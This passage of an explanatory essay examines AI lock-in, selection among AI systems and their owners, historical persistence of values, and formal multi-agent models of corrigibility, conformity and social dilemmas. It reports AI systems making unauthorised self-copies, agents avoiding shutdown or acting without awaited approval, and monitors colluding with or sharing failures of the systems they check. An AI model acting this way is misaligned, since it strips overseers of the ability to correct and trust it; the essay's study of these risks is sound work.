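where p is its current share, g₁ and g₂ are the two growth factors, and ḡ is the average growth factor. When each type has half the economy, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 / 1.09, or about 0.46 percentage points a year. If all firms have the same values, p is 0 or 1 and nothing changes. Nothing changes either if values make no difference to growth, because g₁ and g₂ are then equal. If inheritance is imperfect, the equation gains another term for how much later versions depart from earlier ones, and this could cancel the effect of selection.

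The example also assumes that growth can continue. After the 500 years, the economy would be about five billion billion times its original size. If resources allowed it to grow only a millionfold, it would reach the limit after about 177 years, when the faster type held roughly a fifth of it. From then on, a firm could grow only at the expense of others. Selection might continue if firms could take one another's resources or customers. If every owner could defend what they had, the mixture would stay as it was, so defence-dominance could protect slower-growing values from being squeezed out.

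Selection can also work through imitation. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The government changed its policy without losing a war. The example also shows that isolation can protect a society from pressure to be like its rivals, but only while the isolation lasts.

### Bostrom and Hendrycks on where selection leads

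Bostrom applied this reasoning to the distant future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People spend time on humour, play, art and friendship, which may have helped their ancestors attract mates and allies. In an economy of minds that can copy themselves, agents that only worked and multiplied might outcompete those that still spent time on them. People might also hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs until no conscious mind was left. The resulting civilisation could be complex, intelligent and productive, but contain nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeeded.

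In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it tends to produce selfishness. An agent is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mother to mate again sooner. Genes that encourage this behaviour can spread even if the lions don't want more descendants.

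Hendrycks thinks AI development clearly meets the conditions for selection. Companies and armies will want different systems for different jobs, which provides variation. Developers base new systems on old ones, or at least reuse designs and training data, so successive versions resemble each other. Users will adopt and copy some systems more than others. A new generation of AI could take far less time to produce than a human generation, so selection could work much faster than in biology.

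Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals help each other would lead AI systems to help people. An agent that returns favours will help people only while they have something to offer. Selection for helping relatives would lead AI systems to help other AI systems, and selection between groups would protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups of AI alone. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

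Hendrycks cites the change from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules people could inspect, to systems that teach themselves and are much harder to understand as evidence that competition already erodes safety. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it shows little about selfishness, because people chose the new systems for being more useful.

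### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think this human choice undermines much of the argument. They accept that AI development may meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, but they distinguish clear cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In clear cases, blind variation produces many small changes, which parents pass on to their offspring. AI developers instead make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich think this process is closer to animal domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience and gentleness.

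One of Hendrycks's own examples fits this reply. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually adopted the technology behind Chrome. Competition was intense, but people were selecting for a browser that worked well. But breeders can select only for what they can observe, and Hendrycks notes that a system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is.

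Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems to copy, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where people no longer control selection. Boudry replied that we were much further from dangerous ecosystem scenarios than the paper suggested. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and no amount of observation is certain to reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues don't yet regard this copying as evolution, but it makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

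Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing the genetics. Boudry also argues that a language model that seems to deceive someone has no stake in the result, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This may be true of an individual copy, but if a company keeps the versions that users like and drops the rest, flattery could help a version spread without any copy wanting anything. Both sides agree about the danger of AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich think such systems could gravely endanger human societies, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

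Domestication addresses the fear that AI systems will become selfish better than it addresses the fear that competition will select among their owners. Obedient AI systems serve whoever owns them, so if ruthless owners grow richer than kind ones, these systems will carry out the wishes of the ruthless on a growing scale. Individual alignment could even strengthen inheritance, because an owner's values would pass intact to each new generation of machines. It would also reduce the supply of new values, so selection might stop once only the most successful of the original types remained.

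### Whether kindness has to cost growth

Aligned AI could stop this process. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Suppose one owner wants to build libraries and another palaces. If both are patient, each can have an AI system invest their money as profitably as possible and postpone the spending. Both fortunes grow at the same rate, so their shares stay the same however long they wait. AI systems would earn money and provide protection while their owners took their time deciding what they ultimately wanted. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this "decoupling deliberation from competition".

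Finnveden and colleagues draw on this idea when they describe how values might stabilise by default. People would need to stop dying of old age, technology would need to reach maturity, and AI systems would need to be easy to align with any goal and equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. If all this were true, no set of values would have much of an advantage, and perhaps nobody would need to make a special effort to keep theirs.

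Christiano acknowledges a drawback to the idea. Competition sometimes checks bad thinking, since people who are badly deluded or careless tend to lose influence. If an AI protected their wealth anyway, they could keep it forever and devote it to something worthless. Delegation also can't fully protect owners from manipulation, because a rival may find it easier to change the owners' minds than to outcompete their AI.

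The main difficulty is that some forms of care can't be postponed. A library can be built a century later, but a hungry person needs food now, and a firm that refuses to deceive its customers has to refuse while it is still competing. Hendrycks compares an AI told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so Hendrycks expects it usually to do better. Law enforcement could remove this advantage, but only where the authorities could detect the offence and punish it severely enough.

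How much this matters in the long run depends on whether care takes a constant share of income or a fixed amount. If it takes 5% of a firm's profits, the firm's growth falls from 10% a year to 9.5%. A rival that doesn't pay would still overtake it, though going from 1% of the economy to 99% would take about 2,000 years. A firm worth 100 that also earns 10% a year might instead pay a fixed bill of 1 a year to support a certain number of people. The bill takes a tenth of its earnings in the first year and a smaller share every year after that. In the long run, the firm ends up about 10% smaller than it would have been without the bill, and falls no further behind.

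Feeding a stable human population might be a fixed cost, in which case even permanent competition wouldn't eliminate the firms that paid it. The cost of being honest and obeying the law seems more likely to grow with the business, because larger firms have more opportunities to profit from breaking the rules. Competition might therefore leave people materially comfortable while still selecting against honesty.

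### Whether having many powers prevents lock-in

Dividing the world among many powers spreads the risk. Suppose 100 equally sized powers each have an independent 30% chance of settling on terrible values. If one of them, picked at random, ruled the world, there would be a 30% chance that everything went terribly. If all 100 lasted, about 30% of the world would almost certainly go terribly. The average outcome is the same, but losing everything is far less likely. This benefit shrinks if the powers make the same mistakes, for instance because they all take advice from copies of one AI model.

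A world with many powers might also turn out better on average than a world with one. MacAskill notes that a dictatorship loses the gains from trade between people with different moral views. If one group cares most about preserving wild places and another about creating art, each can give up what it values less to get more of what it values most.

Having many powers doesn't by itself prevent lock-in. If defence were permanently stronger than attack, the remedies Bostrom saw for a bad government in a world of many states would be much weaker. Rivals could no longer conquer it, its people could leave only if it let them, and its leaders could ignore happier neighbours. Each government might be as hard to remove as a single world government would be. If attack stayed easy, competition could continue, but it might gradually remove the variety that made having many powers attractive.

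Attempts to control selection can bring back the danger of a single ruler. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent selection. According to a notice from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI* calls for the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". An organisation able to stop anyone in the world from copying an AI system would have enormous power over everyone else. A treaty limited to self-replicating systems would require less power, though someone would still have to detect and stop violations.

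Governments would also have more time to respond to some of these dangers than to others. In the example with growth rates of 8% and 10%, a government would have a century before the faster firms reached even 6% of the economy, and could tax them or change the rules in the meantime. But the first allocation of star systems might happen within a few years, and if defence were strong enough, nobody could later force the new owners to give anything back.

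## Historical evidence on how long values and institutions last

No human institution has existed for a million years, so the permanence claim can't be tested directly against history. But there are historical cases where an early accident became a lasting arrangement, and many more where something that looked permanent ended.

### How early accidents become fixed

A simple model of how chance events can have lasting effects uses an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two-thirds. Hand explains in *History Matters* that the share of red balls eventually settles at some value, but at the start every possible value is equally likely.

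Before the first draw, a forecaster can be 95% sure only that the final share of red will be between 2.5% and 97.5%. Once the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, that range shrinks to between 61% and 79%. At 7,000 red and 3,000 blue, it is 69% to 71%. This fits Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in, because uncertainty is great at first and very small later. The early draws matter much more than the late ones, but no single draw causes the lock-in.

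Both colours survive in this urn. Hand also describes a version in which the majority colour has a higher chance of being drawn than its share of the balls. When two-thirds of the balls are red, for instance, the chance of drawing red is 84%. In this version, the urn soon fills almost entirely with one colour.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied the same kind of process in markets. He imagined two technologies, A and B, that both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose this preference is worth 10 points to a buyer, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. Once A leads by 11 adopters, every later buyer chooses A, even those who prefer B. On average, one technology gets this far ahead after 121 buyers. If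 it is A, then a thousand buyers later a government would have to offer more than 1,001 points to persuade even someone who prefers B to choose B.

Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. A dog running into the road might determine which side everyone ends up on. Small payments to individual drivers would not change it afterwards, but a government could order everyone to switch on the same day. To show that lock-in is permanent, one would therefore have to show that people could not undo it even by acting together.

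### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to the early 1870s, when Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal arms that printed the letters from jamming. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without these arms were coming onto the market, some with the most useful letters in the middle row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

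David argues that typists' training had to match the machines they used. The first touch typists learned on QWERTY, so firms bought QWERTY machines, which gave the next typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. Manufacturers adopted the layout because changing the keys was cheap and typists could not easily change their habits. David concluded that the market had settled on "the wrong system". The main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on a newer layout designed by August Dvorak, and their increased speed covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

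Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the flaws in the Navy's report. In the report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75% faster, while 18 given further QWERTY training became only 28% faster. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. An expert later reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had run the experiment himself.

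Liebowitz and Margolis cited three other studies, which found Dvorak's layout 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, and they saw no clear advantage in these figures. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, objects that in ordinary competition a product with an advantage of this size should win unless something blocks it. Retraining could be that obstacle. If learning the new layout took 83 hours, as in the Navy's course, and made a typist 5% faster, the typist would recover that time only after about 1,740 hours of typing. For someone who types two hours each working day, that is about three and a half years, so most people could reasonably decide not to switch.

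QWERTY has outlived both the jamming problem and the typewriter, but the alternatives seem at most slightly better. Its survival doesn't show that people would keep a layout half as fast. A set of values that made life terrible would presumably face more pressure to change than a keyboard that wastes a few minutes a day.

### Traces of the slave trade and medieval pogroms

Keyboards are also a poor guide to values. To study how long values last, economists have tested whether places or peoples that went through some distant event still differ from others today. *Persistence* (Sevilla, 2023) re-analysed seven of these studies. In one, Nunn and Wantchekon asked whether Africans whose ancestors suffered more from the slave trade, mostly between 1400 and 1900, were less trusting in 2005. They controlled for how badly the trade had affected the place where each person now lived, to separate inherited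 mistrust from the effect of poor local institutions. In another, Voigtländer and Voth asked whether places in Germany where people attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 saw more antisemitic violence between 1920 and 1945.

Both studies found a link. In Sevilla's re-analysis, one standard deviation more exposure to the slave trade goes with 0.19 standard deviations less trust. The corresponding figure for the medieval pogroms and later violence is 0.11. After Sevilla corrected for the number of tests, only one of the several kinds of later violence was still clearly linked to the pogroms. Treated as simple correlations, these figures mean that the slave trade accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, and the pogroms for about 1% of the variation in later violence. An effect that is still detectable after almost 600 years is remarkable, but it is far from lock-in, since knowing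 exactly what each town did in 1349 would hardly have helped anyone predict what it would do in the 1930s.

A third study, by Nunn, found a much larger link, of 0.49 standard deviations, between the slave trade and low incomes in 2000. But it had so little data that Sevilla estimates a statistically significant result would exaggerate the true effect about threefold. When Sevilla used distance from the coast to test whether the slave trade had caused the low incomes, the effect disappeared after controlling for each region's prosperity before colonisation.

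Even the small effects may not be real. Neighbouring towns tend to share a climate, a religion and much else, so ten of them may provide little more information than one. In simulations for *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each one a "historical" score and a "modern" score. The two sets of scores were unrelated, but within each set nearby towns got similar numbers. A reliable test should find a significant link by chance about 5% of the time, but a test that ignored the similarity between neighbours found one in 38% of the simulations.

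In an earlier version of this work, *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) replaced the historical variable in 27 published studies with random numbers that clustered on the map in the same way. The random numbers often fitted the modern data better than the real historical data did. When Conley and Kelly corrected 30 studies for clustering and broad regional trends, only two remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Most of the original papers had reported a probability of one in a thousand or less that chance alone would produce their result.

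Conley and Kelly say that this doesn't prove the effects are absent, because the data may be too weak to reveal them. The objection applies to some studies more than others. Sevilla found signs of the problem in the study of trust but not in the study of pogroms, which compared nearby towns. Nobody has established whether such effects usually fade. This matters for permanence, because an effect that halves every century will be about a thousandth of its original size after a thousand years.

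### What ended past regimes

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden and colleagues, Forethought) groups the causes of past instability into four: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish soldiers and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also change a society without conquering it, as Japan's return to guns showed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

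New technology has changed values as well as borders. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and it probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

The evidence on leaders' deaths is less clear. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Sandberg estimates that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average. Both may be right, because a small average gain can include a few very large ones. If nine dictators in ten fell to coups or invasions and gained nothing, while the tenth, perhaps a Stalin or a Mao, ruled for another 40 years, the average gain would be four years.

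Sandberg's figure also describes what would happen if ageing ended and every other danger stayed the same. Suppose foreign intervention, succession, new technology and rebellion each have a 2% chance of ending a regime in any year. The combined risk is 8% a year, and the average regime lasts 12.5 years. Removing only succession raises the average to about 17 years. Removing two causes raises it to 25 years, and removing three raises it to 50. If all four were removed, only something else could end the regime. Removing every cause could therefore extend a regime's life greatly, even if removing one adds only a few years.

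By the same arithmetic, if a single overlooked cause of collapse remained, and it struck only once in 100,000 years on average, the regime would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

### From centuries to a million years

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that past instability is only weak evidence against future stability, since an institution with loyal AI staff might remove each of the known causes. The logic is sound, but history also shows that institutions can fall to causes they didn't foresee. Aztec rulers could prepare for revolts and for wars with their neighbours, but hardly for an invasion from an unknown continent. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and they admit that they have no argument that would identify every way AI systems' values might drift.

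Long-lived institutions are equally weak evidence of permanence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have achieved something like lock-in. The liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have survived for about 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AI enforces. But the modifications were large. The original Constitution protected slavery, and it took a civil war and several amendments to reverse this. The document has lasted partly because people could change what it required. People also picked this example after seeing that it had survived, and most constitutions other countries adopted in the following century are gone.

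The urn shows roughly how little we can learn from 250 years of survival. Each year is a draw, and a red ball means that the institution survives. If the first 250 draws were all red, the urn now holds 251 red balls and one blue, so the institution will almost certainly survive next year. But the chance that the next million draws are all red is 251 in 1,000,251, or about 1 in 4,000. This calculation assumes that we know only the institution's age. Anyone who puts the chance much higher needs an argument about how AI would change the odds.

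Historically, the destruction of value systems has tended to last longer than their dominance. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The Catholic Church later lost its dominance. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. The Cathars have not returned, even though nobody has had to suppress them for more than six centuries. Values can therefore disappear permanently even if the institution that destroyed them later loses power, and a world could lose many values this way without ever having a permanent ruler.

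## Formal models: safe parts that make an unsafe whole

The composition claim concerns harm that nobody intends, unlike the crusade against the Cathars, which was meant to destroy them. In a formal model, researchers can assume that every part behaves perfectly and then work out what the parts do together.

A property composes under a given way of combining parts if the whole has the property whenever every part does. When bricks are stacked into a wall, redness composes but lightness doesn't, because a wall of light bricks may be very heavy. For AI, the question is whether individual alignment in every agent is enough for system-level safety. Conversely, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that bad behaviour by the parts needn't have a bad effect overall. For example, a greedy buyer and a greedy seller may settle on a fair price.

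### Ten obedient agents

Suppose ten owners each have an AI agent that can take an action that gains its owner 3 but takes 0.5 from each of the ten owners, including its own. If k of the other agents act, an owner gets 3 − 0.5(k + 1) if their agent also acts and −0.5k if it holds back. Acting is better for the owner by 2.5 for any k, so a loyal agent will act whatever the others do. When all ten agents act, each owner ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. Each would have had 0 if all ten agents had held back, so every owner is worse off even though every agent made the best choice for its owner.

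Inspecting one of these agents would not reveal the problem, because the agent takes the same action for the same reason whatever the size of the group, and whether that action does harm depends on how many agents there are. With n owners, each ends up with 3 − 0.5n, which is a gain of 0.5 in a group of five, nothing in a group of six, and a loss in any larger group.

Economists call this a social dilemma. Such dilemmas existed long before computers, but Hammond and colleagues think AI could make them worse by removing the technical, legal and social obstacles that now hold people back. For example, anyone could phone every restaurant in town to reserve a table, then choose one later and cancel the rest. Few people would bother, but an AI assistant could make all the reservations within minutes.

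### What an agreement would need

Agents that foresee this loss might negotiate to avoid it. If all ten owners sign a binding contract to hold back, each owner's payoff rises from −2 to 0. If every violation is detected, the contract needs a penalty of more than 2.5 for anyone who acts. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 5.

Owners may not need a contract if they expect to keep interacting. Suppose every agent holds back until one acts, after which they all act in every round. The agent that acts first gains 2.5 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to hold back as long as the chance of another round stays above 56%. But the agents have to notice the violation, and their retaliation hurts those that held back as much as the one that acted first.

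Agreements also get harder as the number of parties grows. In the ten-player game, owners who agree to hold back benefit only if at least seven of them sign. If exactly seven sign, each gets −1.5, slightly better than the −2 they would get without an agreement, but the three who refused get +1.5, so everyone would prefer to be one of the three. With 1,000 owners and the same payoffs, seven who held back would each lose 496.5 instead of 497. Unless there are few parties, someone has to be able to bind those who would rather stay out.

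So far, the people harmed have also been the ones negotiating. Suppose instead that each action harms none of the owners but harms ten bystanders by 0.5 each. The total harm of 5 still exceeds the 3 that the action is worth to its owner, but the owners now have nothing to negotiate about. The bystanders would be willing to pay 4 between them to stop the action, but to do so they need money, someone to represent them and a way into the negotiation, and people who haven't been born yet have none of these.

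Bargaining can fail even when both parties take part, if one has private information. Suppose one firm would gain 6 if another stopped some activity. The activity earns the second firm either 2 or 5, with equal chances, and only the second firm knows which. An offer just above 5 is sure to succeed and leaves the first firm a gain of almost 1. An offer just above 2 succeeds half the time and leaves a gain of almost 4 when it does, for an average of almost 2. An agent loyal to the first firm therefore makes the low offer. Half the time the second firm refuses it, even though both firms would have gained from a deal at 5.5.

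A more intelligent agent with the same information would make the same offer. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI may not solve failures of this kind, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. But AI could help in a more specific way, because other parties can read an agent's code. The agent might then be able to prove things about itself that a human negotiator could only assert.

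### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues would class the ten-player game, like the flooded queue, as conflict. Their other two categories are miscoordination, in which agents with the same aim choose actions that clash, and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

To illustrate miscoordination, researchers trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Collusion includes cases where pricing programs learn to keep prices high. It also threatens safety research, because many proposals use one AI system to check another, and the two might cooperate against the people relying on the check.

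Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse as the systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents are already succeeding at what they are trying to do.

The taxonomy adds seven risk factors, which overlap and can each contribute to more than one kind of failure:

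- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't, as in the failed deal between the two firms.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly changes what the whole group does.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents keep adapting to one another, which can create feedback loops like the one in the flash crash.
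- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit everyone.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: connected agents create new openings for attackers, who can, for example, divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

### Errors that happen together

Agents can also fail together even when their aims don't conflict. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least ten agents fail on the same day is about 8 in 100 million. If all the errors have the same cause, either every agent fails or none does, so the chance is 1 in 100, which is about 130,000 times higher. Testing a single agent can't distinguish these cases, because the agent fails on 1% of days in both.

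The advantage of a shared cause is that failures happen on fewer days. With independent errors, there is a 63% chance each day that at least one agent fails, compared with 1% if they all fail together. Which is safer depends on whether any single failure does damage or only many at once. A hospital can probably cover for one broken scheduling agent, but not for 100. When only many failures at once do damage, even a small shared risk accounts for most of the danger, as with the backup copies. If each agent has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others, the chance of at least ten failures is still about 1 in 1,000.

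Anderson argues that shared causes of misbehaviour are likely, because many agents work in the same environment. If some feature of an AI company's central code repository made agents misbehave, every agent that worked there could encounter it. The problem extends to monitoring. If an agent misbehaves 1% of the time and an independent monitor misses 1% of those cases, misbehaviour gets through 1 time in 10,000. But if the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses every case, misbehaviour gets through 1 time in 100. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models.

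### Agents that defer alone but not together

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives the agent a reason to accept correction.

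This result holds only if the person knows enough to judge. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. The agent must also expect the person to choose well. In a two-player model from *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an agent that expects the person to pick the worst option never asks.

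*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether AI systems that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible together. An earlier version of the paper describes two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. If either system were switched off, the other would wait, because waiting would be worth 5 and acting 4. When both are running, it is stable for both to wait, but also for both to act, because a nation whose system waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a system should act if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to act.

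The published version removes the rivalry. Two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, under the same manager, and everyone receives the same payoff. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the payoff is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes. When asked to approve or block a campaign worth u, the manager approves it with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1), and so wrongly blocks a campaign worth 1 in 27% of cases. The agents choose simultaneously and can't talk to each other.

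When the other agent is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each waits. But if both are running and both wait, the first agent expects 0.39 and could raise this to 0.41 by launching. Once it launches, the second agent expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random. The first agent then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited. Each launches because the manager, given the choice, might run only the other campaign.

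The proof starts with a threshold for when an agent waits for this manager. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it waits only if the expected value of its action is no more than half the variance away from zero. Above that limit, it is confident enough to act rather than risk the manager's mistakes. For one campaign alone, the limit is 0.5, and the expected value of 0.48 is just below it.

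When the other agent is certain to act, the same test applies to what the first agent's action adds to the result. If the two payoffs add up, the other agent's contribution cancels out and the test doesn't change. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. If the payoffs interact, the test can change. By launching as well, the first advertising agent adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. It expects this gain to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit is now 0.16. The expected gain has fallen by a fifth but the variance by two-thirds, so the agent is now too confident to wait.

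The example uses agents that are only barely corrigible, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same effect for many other ways of combining payoffs. A more important condition is that the manager makes mistakes. If the agents trusted the manager never to err, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, because the manager could pick the best available combination. The agents also know that they disagree about the campaigns, yet neither changes its mind. Letting them talk or take turns might restore their willingness to wait or make things worse.

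### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Agents can also lead one another away from what they would choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, set up groups of 50 copies of a language model and gave each copy one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". They repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion, and asked which one it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted one formula:

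½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first), β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest and with any outside field.

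Suppose β is 2 and h, the bias toward the first opinion, is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, each agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group will normally settle on it. But if 94% of the group already hold the second opinion, each agent chooses the second 94% of the time, and the group stays where it is. If h is raised to 0.3, the group moves to the first opinion from any starting point.

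De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a trap exists for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. In one run, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after they removed the added agents. This resembles lock-in on a small scale because the outcome depends on a past event that no agent remembers. In a finite group, though, chance would eventually undo it.

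The title uses the word "misalignment" loosely, since an agent in this study counts as aligned if it holds its model's default opinion, even about cats and dogs. The agents also exchanged no arguments, and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

The order in which agents speak can also matter. In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model play a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The copies took turns assessing each invented loan application, and the last to speak made the decision. Changing only the order moved the approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, even with large models. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first. Independent voting removed the effect of order, but when a small model combined the votes, it approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit.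 Bajaj and colleagues treat this as evidence that individual alignment doesn't carry over to groups, but giving a model a role and some rules does little to establish that it was aligned.

### Faulty agents or divided owners

These results show that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but how often the whole is unsafe depends on numbers the models assume. If each action in the ten-player game lowered every owner's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.5, all ten players would act and each owner would gain 1 overall. When Agrawal and colleagues call collective incorrigibility the norm, they mean across the mathematical functions they tried, not among deployed systems.

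A sceptic might also say that the ten-player game has nothing to do with alignment, because the owners' interests conflict and ten loyal human employees would have done the same. If so, the owners need a law or a contract, and better AI would not help. Hammond and colleagues partly agree, since agents can do little for principals who are completely opposed. But they think such cases are fairly rare, and that well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts that leave everyone worse off. Agents that were good at finding and keeping agreements could help with those conflicts.

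Developers could also build agents that care about people other than their owners. In the ten-player game, an action takes 4.5 in total from the other nine owners. An agent that gave their losses half as much weight as its own owner's would count this as 2.25, which is less than the 2.5 its owner gains, so it would still act. The weight would have to be above 56% for it to hold back. Among 100 owners, a weight of just over 5% would be enough, because the same action hurts many more people. A small weight on other people's losses can therefore prevent harm spread over a large population, but it does much less to protect a small group of rivals. Owners would also have a reason to avoid such agents, since anyone who switched to a completely loyal one would gain 2.5.

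Conflict between owners can't explain the advertising case, where there is one manager and everyone wants the same profit, or the opinion groups, where no agent has an owner with a stake in the answer. In these cases, the sceptic can instead question whether the parts were safe. Conformity is a trait of each agent, and a developer could measure it by showing a single agent a made-up list of other agents' opinions. A developer could also check whether an agent still waits for approval when it believes another agent is about to act. Tests like these would still examine one system at a time, but they would measure how it responds to other agents. They would find nothing wrong with the agents in the ten-player game, because those agents already do exactly what their owners want.

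## Scenarios: how many obedient AI systems could sideline people

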